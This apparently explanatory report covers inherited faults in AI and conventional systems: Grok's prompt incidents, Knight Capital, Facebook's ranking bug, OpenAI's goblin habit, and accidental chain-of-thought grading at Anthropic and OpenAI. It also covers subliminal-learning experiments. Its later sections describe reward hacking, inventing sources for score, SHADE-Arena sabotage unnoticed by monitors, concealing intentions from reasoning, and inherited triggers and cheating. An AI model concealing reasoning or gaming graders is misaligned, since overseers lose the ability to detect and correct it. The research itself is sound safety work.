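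The dates don't show which change mattered more. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the deliberate change no later than 6 July. If that is right, Grok ran for a day or more with the new line but without the old ones, and a sharp decline only after the old ones arrived would support xAI's account. However, Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI told Fortune that xAI had changed the prompt on Monday 7 July, in which case the two changes may have been only hours apart. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, reported that Grok was criticising Hollywood's "Jewish executives" soon after Musk announced improvements on 4 July. The old code returned late on 7 July, so it cannot explain any such posts made before then.

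Deliberate changes to the prompt had a strong effect on Grok's answers. The New York Times put political questions to several versions, and The Decoder reported that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. These tests measured political slant, so they don't show that the new line in the prompt alone could have led Grok to praise Hitler.

Some outside evidence suggests that the old instructions were real. One of them described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* quotes the same wording from prompts that xAI had published earlier. xAI had announced on 15 May 2025 that it would publish its prompts, so this line was probably still in use after that date. If the company retired all the old instructions together, they had been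 out of use for less than eight weeks.

Ha reported that the historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok into offensive posts, and called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified". Grok made Nazi references in some replies to people who had not asked for them, which counts against Musk's remark that the bot had been too compliant with users. It counts less against the explanation that old instructions caused the posts, since a reply can pick up the tone of a thread that someone else has filled with hate speech.

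Outsiders cannot check whether the old lines were in Grok's prompt during those 16 hours, because xAI had published the prompt's text but not the code that added to it. They also cannot check whether the ablations included the deliberate changes. The old lines may have been harmful only in combination with the new one, in which case both contributed and testing the old lines alone would have been misleading. Sculley and colleagues' principle of entanglement is a reason to expect such an interaction between instructions, but xAI has not published the results that would show whether it happened.

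xAI had blamed individuals for earlier incidents. In February 2025 an xAI engineer said that an employee had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised that employees would no longer be able to edit it without review, as Czopek reported. That safeguard might not have prevented the July incident, because by xAI's account an update to other code brought the retired lines back without anyone editing the prompt's text.

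xAI said that it deleted the old instructions and restructured the system. In March 2026, Reuters' *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) passed on a Sky News report that X was looking into hateful posts by Grok again. Nobody gave a cause. If the report is correct, either the repair was incomplete or Grok can produce such posts without the old code, and the second seems more likely given how many other things affect its replies.

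### Knight Capital: nine-year-old code behind a reused flag

Regulators rarely get to examine an AI company's code after a fault, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined the trading firm Knight Capital's code after its loss. Sculley and colleagues used that loss as a warning about dead code, which they described as experimental. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) shows that the code was instead an ordinary feature that Knight had once used and then abandoned.

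Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones for the stock exchanges. An order for 1,000 shares might become ten orders for 100 shares each. A feature named Power Peg counted the shares bought so that it would stop at 1,000. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, where other software could still activate it. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. Power Peg would no longer stop once an order was filled, but Knight didn't discover this because it didn't test the feature after the change.

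In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old Power Peg flag, so that a "yes" would now activate the new code. From 27 July, a technician copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages but missed one, where a "yes" would still activate Power Peg. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

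The exchange's programme started on 1 August. Seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth received 212 orders carrying the flag, and for each one it kept sending orders to the market without counting what it had already bought or sold. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares, and lost over $460 million.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automatic e-mails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that they were an opportunity to find and fix the fault before trading began.

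In one attempt to stop the losses, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the losses worse. Returning to an earlier version is a standard response to a bad update, and Anthropic did it successfully in September 2025. But at Knight, incoming orders still carried the flag and Power Peg was still on those seven servers, so they began to make the same error as the eighth.

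The engineers of 2012 knew that Power Peg existed, since they planned to delete it and reuse its flag. They evidently did not know that the 2005 change had disabled its counter. Someone who remembered both facts might have refused to reuse the flag, but a test in 2005 would have revealed the problem without relying on anyone's memory. The SEC suggested a written rule requiring such a test, and a check by a second technician in 2012. Daniel Hawke, an SEC official, said in the agency's announcement of the case that brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned.

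Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because of leftover test data. After a weekend disaster test, one of its trading desks was still using the test's artificial data to quote prices when the market opened on Monday. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send orders by mistake.

This account is more reliable than a company's description of its own failure, because the SEC could demand records and had no product to defend. However, the order was a settlement, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight's router also used no machine learning, so the case applies to AI products mainly through their serving code, which uses flags in the same way. A fault in a model's weights would leave investigators no flag to trace.

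### Facebook: a ranking fault that lay dormant for two years

Facebook's feed is closer to today's AI products, since automated systems decide which posts each user sees. These systems can downrank a post, which makes it less prominent without deleting it. The posts Facebook downranks include those from accounts that have repeatedly spread claims its fact-checkers found false.

In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed that posts the system should have downranked were spreading widely. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) describes the company's internal report on the bug. Accounts that had repeatedly spread misinformation gained up to 30% more views. Downranking also failed for some posts that probably contained nudity or violence, and for Russian state media. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times while the engineers looked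 for the cause. They fixed the bug on 11 March 2022, about five months after noticing the problem.

According to the internal documents, the fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, at least 21 months later. Facebook has not published what triggered it, which could have been new kinds of post, heavier use or a change elsewhere in the ranking system. It is also unclear whether the faulty code was old and forgotten or still being worked on regularly. The case is good evidence that a fault can stay harmless for years in a large ranking system and then take months to trace, but weaker evidence that lost knowledge caused the delay in tracing it.

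Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the fault but disputed its importance. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, told The Verge that the company had found inconsistencies in downranking on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) reported that he later said The Verge had "vastly overstated" the problem and that it had affected very few views. He said that most posts do not qualify for downranking and that other protections had continued to work.

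This is hard to reconcile with the internal report, which said that up to half of all feed views had been exposed to potential risks. Both statements could be true if half of the views passed through the faulty code but only a few involved a post that it should have downranked. Meta could have resolved this by publishing the number of affected posts and views. The 30% figure isn't enough, because it is a relative increase for certain accounts, given without the number of views they had before the increase.

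### How these cases became public

Anthropic published its report voluntarily and noted that it does not usually share this much technical detail about its systems. xAI explained the posts after they had caused a public scandal. The SEC investigated Knight because the firm had disrupted the stock market, and the public learned about Facebook's fault because someone leaked an internal document to a journalist. Without a scandal, a regulator or a leak, a company can repair an old fault without disclosing it, so these cases cannot show how common such faults are.

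These cases may also overstate the importance of old parts, because each involves an old part or a long-standing fault. Of the three faults in Anthropic's report, only the one in the top-k operation involved an old workaround, and the other two came from recent changes. The share across all incidents at all companies might be higher or lower, but no company has published such a count.

A company also chooses which cause to name. Blaming obsolete code can be convenient because it suggests that no current employee or policy was at fault, and xAI had an obvious interest in drawing attention away from its deliberate changes to Grok. Anthropic's explanation is somewhat more credible because it reflected less well on its current staff, who had removed the workaround themselves.

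The dormant periods were longer in conventional software than in AI systems. Knight's code lay dormant for nine years and Facebook's fault for about two, compared with months at Anthropic and probably weeks at xAI. Part of the difference must be that the AI companies are younger. Grok was only twenty months old in July 2025, so it could not have contained a nine-year-old fault of its own. Old faults may accumulate in AI products as their serving code ages, or the companies may rewrite that code so often that few faults last.

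None of the published accounts reports whether the people who wrote the old component had left. Staff turnover may have mattered at Knight, where nine years had passed, but the SEC did not discuss it. At Anthropic, the engineers who removed the workaround after eight months may also have added it.

All four faults also had visible effects within days, such as a surge in complaints, hateful posts or a sudden loss of money. Nobody has such a reason to investigate gradual drift, so most of it will not appear in incident reports, however openly companies publish them.

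## Incident reports: training faults carried from one model to the next

Companies seldom publish accounts of gradual drift, but OpenAI published one, *Where the goblins came from*, in April 2026. Over about half a year, its models had mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, usually in metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to the reward for an optional ChatGPT personality that produced only a small share of responses. The habit had spread to responses for users who had not chosen that personality, and then to a new model that did not offer it.

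### From one personality to the next model

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1, though the habit may have begun earlier. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Staff did not consider the increases alarming at the time.

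GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and staff and users noticed an even bigger rise. This time, staff looked at where the words appeared. The system prompt for Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose, included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On those figures, the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions of the word as the average response elsewhere.

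OpenAI withdrew the personality in mid-March. It also filtered creature words out of its training data and removed the reward that favoured creatures. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. When OpenAI began testing it in Codex, staff noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress them. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April, six days after GPT-5.5 came out.

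The instruction in Codex is a workaround that could become a legacy component if it stays in place once later models no longer have the habit. OpenAI has at least published the reason for the instruction and a command that starts Codex without it.

### How OpenAI found the cause

With help from Codex, staff compared the scores of RL training attempts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of attempts at the same task that did not. Comparing within a task matters because some tasks, such as a request for a fantasy story, might lead to both more goblins and higher scores. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets that staff checked, it gave higher scores to the attempts with either word.

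The reward explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not in other responses, because OpenAI had applied it only when the model was following the Nerdy prompt. Staff therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without that prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. A model uses the same weights for all its personalities, so training that changes one can easily change the others.

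OpenAI explained the spread to later models as a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention creatures, so the model learns to mention creatures more often. Some of its answers then become supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, and training on them makes such mentions even more likely, whichever personality the user has chosen. Staff searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further checks showed that mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons was also a tic, while most mentions of frogs were relevant.

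OpenAI tested some parts of this explanation more directly than others:

| Step in the explanation | What OpenAI measured | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured creatures | Scores for attempts at the same task, with and without the words | That this preference drove the rise |
| The habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt | Similar rises with and without the prompt | That Nerdy training caused both |
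| SFT examples passed the habit on | Many creature words in GPT-5.5's examples | That these examples made GPT-5.5 use the words more |

The difference in scores is a correlation. OpenAI designed the reward to favour playful answers, which are probably more likely to mention goblins, so the word itself may not have affected the score. Staff could check this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in a high-scoring answer and scoring it again, but OpenAI did not report such a test. If the word itself earned a bonus, removing it would solve the problem, but a general reward for playfulness might produce a new verbal tic even after the model stopped mentioning goblins.

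The habit increased similarly with and without the Nerdy prompt, as one would expect if it had spread from Nerdy training. Both increases could also have had a common cause, such as another reward that favoured creatures under every prompt. That is less likely, because OpenAI's comparison of scores would probably have exposed such a reward too.

The evidence is weakest for the role of the SFT examples. Since GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI knew the cause, the company may have trained it with the faulty reward as well as on the examples, and either could explain the extra goblins. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, but this is little evidence of the cause, because Nerdy produced two thirds of the mentions and withdrawing it would have reduced them anyway. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether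 their examples contain creatures. Researchers make such comparisons in laboratory experiments on inherited traits, but OpenAI did not report one for the goblins.

Comparing consecutive releases could detect the rise in "goblin", whereas the flattery in the earlier calculation grew too slowly for this. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contained "goblin" before GPT-5.1, and the share then rose by 175%. A test of 1,000 prompts would usually find no goblins in either release. Testers would need about 47,000 answers from each release for an expected standard score of 1.96. A company can easily collect that many from live conversations. OpenAI detected the rise in November but judged it harmless. If staff had broken down the figures by personality then, they might have found the cause before GPT-5.5 started training.

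### Why graders should not see the reasoning

Anyone who talked to the models could notice the goblins. Researchers worry that a different training fault, accidentally letting a grader read a model's chain of thought, could make the model stop writing something down, which is much harder to notice.

Developers use the chain of thought to check for misconduct. *CoT Monitoring* describes how OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to watch a more advanced model for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In coding tasks, GPT-4o was much better at catching this when it could read the model's reasoning than when it could see only the model's actions and output.

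If the grader can also read the model's reasoning, training may teach the model to leave anything that would lower its score out of that reasoning. Suppose the tax firm's grader gives one point for citing a section of the tax code and half a point for admitting that the model cannot find one. The grader does not check whether the section exists, but it gives no points if the reasoning shows that the model made it up.

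| The model's attempt | Score if the grader sees only the answer | Score if the grader also sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a section and mentions this in its reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Invents a section and does not mention this | 1 | 1 |
| Admits in its answer that it cannot find the section | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both graders encourage the model to invent sections. The first gives the model no reason to hide this, so a separate monitor can read its reasoning and alert the firm. The second gives its highest score to a model that invents sections without mentioning it, so the monitor finds nothing.

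### One error in several Claude models

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, listed several such mistakes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The earliest concerns Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), was visible to graders, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to prevent this. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the company's tests of the model, to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

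In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that a technical error had let the model's reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (single attempts at a task). A disproportionate share of these came late in training, and all of them involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a subject related to misuse.

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, disclosed a much larger error. In about 8% of RL episodes, the code that calculates the reward had access to the chain of thought. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. February's system card was therefore incomplete, and a careful reader would have concluded from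 it that graders had almost never had access to Opus 4.6's reasoning.

The problem continued in later models. It affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7, according to a reader's comment on a forum copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that technical errors had again exposed the reasoning, but in only about 0.1% of episodes.

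### Did the exposure change the models?

Anthropic does not know whether the error affected how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it plausibly did. One of its tests, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and measures how often the model completes both without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never succeeded when they wrote long chains of thought, while Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of such cases.

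Opus 4.6 also did better on this test than Opus 4.5, mentioning the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time compared with 74%. In February, Anthropic suggested two reasons why its newer models might leave such things out. They had learned partly from reasoning that older models had written, and they sometimes wrote similar reasoning in their answers, where graders are supposed to read it. But both reasons also apply to Opus 4.5, so they do not easily explain the difference. The error Anthropic disclosed in April is a better candidate, since the company reported it for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may also simply have been more capable.

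Comparisons between later models count against a large effect. The share of affected episodes fell from 7.8% for Opus 4.7 to 0.1% for Opus 4.8, but the two models did about equally well at completing side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic also measured how well its models can control their own reasoning, for example by avoiding a certain word when told to. This ability peaked with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, then declined in the next two releases. If exposure to the error were the main cause, Opus 4.7 should have been close to Mythos Preview, since almost the same share of its episodes was affected.

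None of these comparisons is conclusive, because each model differs from the previous one in many ways. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 could also underestimate the effect. If Opus 4.8 learned from the reasoning of models affected by the error, it could have inherited their habits even though its own graders rarely saw its reasoning.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview was hiding information in its choice of words or punctuation. It replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase, which would destroy most such codes. The model solved mathematical problems just as well, which ruled out this possibility, at least for mathematics. The test would not detect a model that leaves unflattering thoughts out of its reasoning.

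### An incentive from several generations back

Like its recent predecessors, Mythos Preview began its reasoning training by imitating transcripts from earlier Claude models. Anthropic explained in a footnote that those models had learned the same way from still earlier ones, going back to models that had "some incentives to minimize harmful content" in their reasoning. It called this the main indirect incentive of that kind that it knew of.

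The incentive may predate Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, parts of the training process for earlier models could have penalised unwanted content in their reasoning, but the company did not use those parts for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Anthropic had therefore stopped using them by November 2025, when it published the system card for Opus 4.5. If they created the incentive, they may still have influenced a model that it released the following April.

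This is the closest documented match to the tax firm's word limit, which kept shortening answers after someone deleted it. The main difference is that Anthropic knows where its incentive came from. However, the only evidence is the company's own description of its training, and Anthropic gave no estimate of how much of the effect remains.

If each model generation passes on a fraction f of a habit to the next, and nothing else changes the habit, fᵍ of it is left after g generations. With f = 0.8, about half is left after three generations, and with f = 0.5, only an eighth. The effect of an old incentive should therefore fade unless f is close to 1 or something renews the habit. Mentions of goblins probably increased because the Nerdy reward was still in use while OpenAI trained new models.

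Anthropic's filtering could also have renewed the habit. Some of the examples it took from earlier models had passed through filters that could read the chain of thought. If those filters removed examples with objectionable reasoning, each new model would have learned from reasoning that looked cleaner than what the previous model produced. This is only a possibility, because Anthropic did not describe what the filters removed.

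### Redwood's criticism of Anthropic

Redwood Research argued that after the small error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its process to prevent graders from seeing a model's reasoning again. The company missed the larger error, which affected several models before anyone fixed it. Redwood was more concerned about later systems than about Mythos Preview. As AI companies leave more of their development work to AI, they will have more code that no person has checked closely, and a mistake of this kind could have much worse consequences.

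Redwood also thought that the larger error would have been easy to find. It suggested that a member of staff could look at 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one is:

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

The check has only about a 1% chance of catching an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, and raising that to 95% would take about 30,000 examples. Redwood accepted that such a check would probably have missed the small error in Opus 4.6. It would also have missed the larger error if the checker had not known that graders should never see the reasoning.

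Its other suggestion was an automatic test in which engineers change only the chain of thought in an attempt and recalculate the reward. If the score clearly changes, the grader can see the reasoning. Redwood estimated that one person should have been able to notice the fault in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching it before training would have taken a couple of weeks. These are guesses made without seeing Anthropic's code, but both checks are simple enough that the estimates seem reasonable.

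Though critical, Redwood praised Anthropic for disclosing the errors. It also acknowledged that the company's safety case for Mythos Preview did not depend much on reading the model's reasoning, so it did not regard the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, thought that Claude models do reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models, largely because of Anthropic's training. But he doubted that the accidental exposure was the main cause. He gave more weight to Claude sometimes reasoning in its answers, where graders can penalise what it writes, and thought that the transcripts from older models might also contribute.

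Some readers disagreed about whether the exposure could have had any effect. One pointed out that code can check the results of the affected tasks, such as whether a program opened the right file, so the reasoning should not have affected the score. Another replied that a company would probably also use a model to grade conduct, and that this grader would mark down an attempt in which the model planned to cheat. Anthropic reported that preference models, which score how good a response seems, could see the reasoning in some cases, which partly supports the second reader. It did not say how many.

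### OpenAI's scan of past training runs

In the same post, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on apparently avoiding this mistake. But in May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake, which even specialists had been unable to detect from outside. Its staff had built a system to detect when graders could read a model's reasoning and used it to scan previous training runs. They found that graders could do so during the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant.

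OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its report and added information when Redwood asked questions. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood described the evidence and largely agreed with OpenAI that the exposure was unlikely to have done much damage. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

OpenAI's first argument was that seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the grader's scores. A grader that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders that could not see it agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. OpenAI's second argument was that a measure of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the measure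 was unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood concluded that these results make a large effect very unlikely, but they do not exclude a small effect on the grader that changes one important habit. In Redwood's example, a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only for those. They would be 15 in a million of all attempts (1.5% × 0.1%). During training, the model could learn to stop mentioning its wish for power without otherwise changing its reasoning, so OpenAI's measure would stay the same.

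OpenAI's comparison of graders could not detect anything so rare. Two graders with slightly different instructions might plausibly disagree in 3% of cases, in which case a further 1% of disagreement from seeing the reasoning could go unnoticed. One per cent of the affected attempts may still be a large amount of training. Redwood guessed that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training might have involved ten trillion tokens, which gives:

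10¹³ × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

Redwood thought this was plausibly more training than almost any published experiment on the subject had used, even after allowing for how rarely the grader's view might matter. OpenAI keeps the amount secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot check.

OpenAI did report experiments in which it deliberately let graders see the reasoning. This did not substantially change the features of the reasoning that it measured, such as how confident the model sounded. In all but one of the experiments, graders saw the reasoning in more attempts than they had for any released model. Redwood found this convincing for those features. However, a model might learn to hide a rare bad intention faster than it learns to sound confident, and Redwood recommended that OpenAI test this directly.

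Redwood judged that OpenAI's evidence had removed about 80% of the concern about deploying these models that the news would otherwise have caused. It put the chance that the models had learned to conceal something like a wish for power at perhaps 3%. The conclusion depends on trusting OpenAI, because the company sometimes gave assurances without sharing the evidence for them. Redwood noted that the report would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure people. Redwood also hoped to do more such reviews for AI companies, which might have made it friendlier, though it did publish its doubts.

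Redwood thought that a model's reasoning might become less revealing even if the accidental grading had no effect. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the output of earlier ones, so a new model could inherit reasoning that leaves things out. Training on answers alone can also change how a model reasons. Redwood suspected that both might matter more than the accidental grading, and warned against concentrating on it.

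OpenAI's scan is nevertheless a useful precedent, because it looked for a known fault in old training runs without waiting for a symptom. OpenAI could do this only because it still had enough information about those runs to reconstruct what the graders had seen. A company that deletes such records when it retires a model could not find out whether a later model had inherited the problem.

### Staff departures

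None of these accounts gives staff departures as the cause. OpenAI attributed the goblins to a reward with an unexpected side effect, and Anthropic attributed the exposed reasoning to technical errors. In what it called wild speculation, Redwood suspected that Anthropic's errors arose because many groups had worked on training tasks in parallel and nobody had been responsible for keeping the reasoning hidden in all of them. A reader guessed that the engineers who maintain the software and the safety researchers had not been talking to each other. If either guess is right, the knowledge was still in the company but did not reach the people who needed it.

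The reports don't mention staff departures, but this is only weak evidence that forgetting was not the main problem, since companies rarely discuss personnel in technical reports. The dates also suggest that it was not. The goblins spread from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 in less than six months, and Anthropic's larger error affected at least four models released within a few months of each other. Many of the people who had worked on the earlier models were probably still there when the later ones came out. A fault can therefore pass through several generations of models before staff turnover has had much time to matter.

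OpenAI's investigation would have been harder if more time had passed. Its staff knew what the Nerdy reward was for and could remove it soon after withdrawing the personality. If they had found an unlabelled reward from a personality dropped years earlier, the same comparison of scores would have shown that it favoured goblins, but not what else it did or whether it was safe to delete.

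## Controlled experiments: inherited traits and audits with and without records

OpenAI suspected that its models had picked up their habit of mentioning goblins partly from earlier models' answers. To test for such inheritance, researchers plant a trait in one model, train a second model on its output, and compare the second model with one trained on the output of an unaltered copy of the first. The trait can reach the second model even if the output never mentions it.

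### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". Their main experiment, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) later repeated in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, had six steps:

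1. The researchers wrote a system prompt telling a model that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. This model was the teacher.
2. They gave the teacher short lists of numbers and asked it to continue them.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt about owls. This copy was the student.
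5. They trained a control student in the same way, on numbers from a copy that had no favourite animal.
6. They asked both students to name their favourite animal.

The student model named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control student, according to *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE. Both students had trained on lists of numbers, so the difference must have come from the teacher model's preference for owls.

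Cloud and colleagues also tried a teacher with harmful tendencies. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but students trained on the rest still encouraged crime and violence. In *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, whose headline quotes one such reply, Hughes (2026) reported that the researchers wanted safety checks to examine where models and their training data come from.

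*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference for owls did not carry over when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

### Why the starting point matters

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain this limit. It concerns a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher and takes one small training step towards the teacher's output.

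Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its tendency to write the number 7 is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. Training the teacher to like owls raises b to 0.1, which also raises its tendency to write 7 to 0.1. The student is trained only on the extra sevens. Since both weights affect the sevens equally, training raises each of them by 0.05. The student now writes 7 as often as the teacher and has half of the teacher's liking for owls. If the student had a different base model, its sevens might depend on a and a third weight, c, and copying the teacher's sevens would then not affect its liking for owls.

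The same reasoning works for a model with billions of weights. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that describes how strongly each weight affects each output at the shared starting point. If Δ is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by:

δ = η JᵀJΔ

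Here η is the size of the step. In the example, J is (1, 1), Δ is (0, 0.1) and η is 0.5, which gives δ = (0.05, 0.05). The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is:

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher unless the teacher's change has no effect on the numbers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar result and notes that it depends on both models starting with the same J. If they come from different base models, the formula contains two different matrices, and the overlap can be zero or negative.

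*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theorem does not guarantee that the student keeps moving in the same direction over the many steps of real training. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), a larger change to the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first but can reduce the share of the change that the student reliably recovers.

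Some production pipelines meet the theorem's main condition. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, for example, the model that wrote the examples and the student model that learned from them had the same ancestor. In *Marathoner*, the two models came from different companies, which makes this kind of hidden inheritance less likely, though the student could still learn any habit visible in the examples.

### Replications and failures

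Van der Weijden and co-authors could not repeat the main experiment exactly because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-4.1 fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used.

 

Van der Weijden and colleagues then tested three smaller models whose weights are public. They confirmed the effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, found a weaker one in Google's Gemma 3 4B, and found almost none in Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral.

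Results also varied with the trait. A Qwen student gave Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers when its teacher had preferred him, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Lists of chess moves passed on preferences less strongly than lists of numbers did.

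Some of this variation comes from how researchers train the student. Most of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. A setting called the rank determines how many. For a block of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning changes all 16 million.

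*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences passed on best at intermediate LoRA ranks and not at all under full fine-tuning. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and a preference for dolphins did not pass on at any rank. AI companies probably often use full fine-tuning for their main models, and if so, these experiments may exaggerate the risk.

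However, the effect may not be just an artifact of LoRA. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) produced it without LoRA by training only the part of the student that converts words into numbers. This worked even in models that had shown no sign of the effect under the usual method. They also cite work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher's prompts covered a broad range of subjects, so using a different base model is not a complete safeguard.

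Whether the trait appeared also depended on the student's system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. A company could therefore trigger this latent behaviour by rewording a system prompt, without retraining anything.

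*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why some traits pass from teacher to student and others do not. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its answers in a certain direction. The system prompt about a favourite animal affected the teacher much as adding such a vector would, and the student learned a similar vector from the teacher's output. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference.

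Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the original model prefer those animals, and students did not acquire these preferences either. A developer could therefore use such vectors to predict which traits are likely to spread. Blank and colleagues, like Nief and colleagues, found that preferences passed to students only under low-rank training.

### Skills, hidden triggers and scores

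A one-sentence system prompt can give a model a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether students could inherit a more complicated trait. In one experiment, they trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and in English otherwise. They then trained students only on the teacher's lists of numbers, which contained no names and no French.

| What the student inherited | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
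|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in French after a woman's name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% after a man's name |
| Counting the letters in a text correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% for the original model |
| Trying to cheat in a chess game | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% for the original model |

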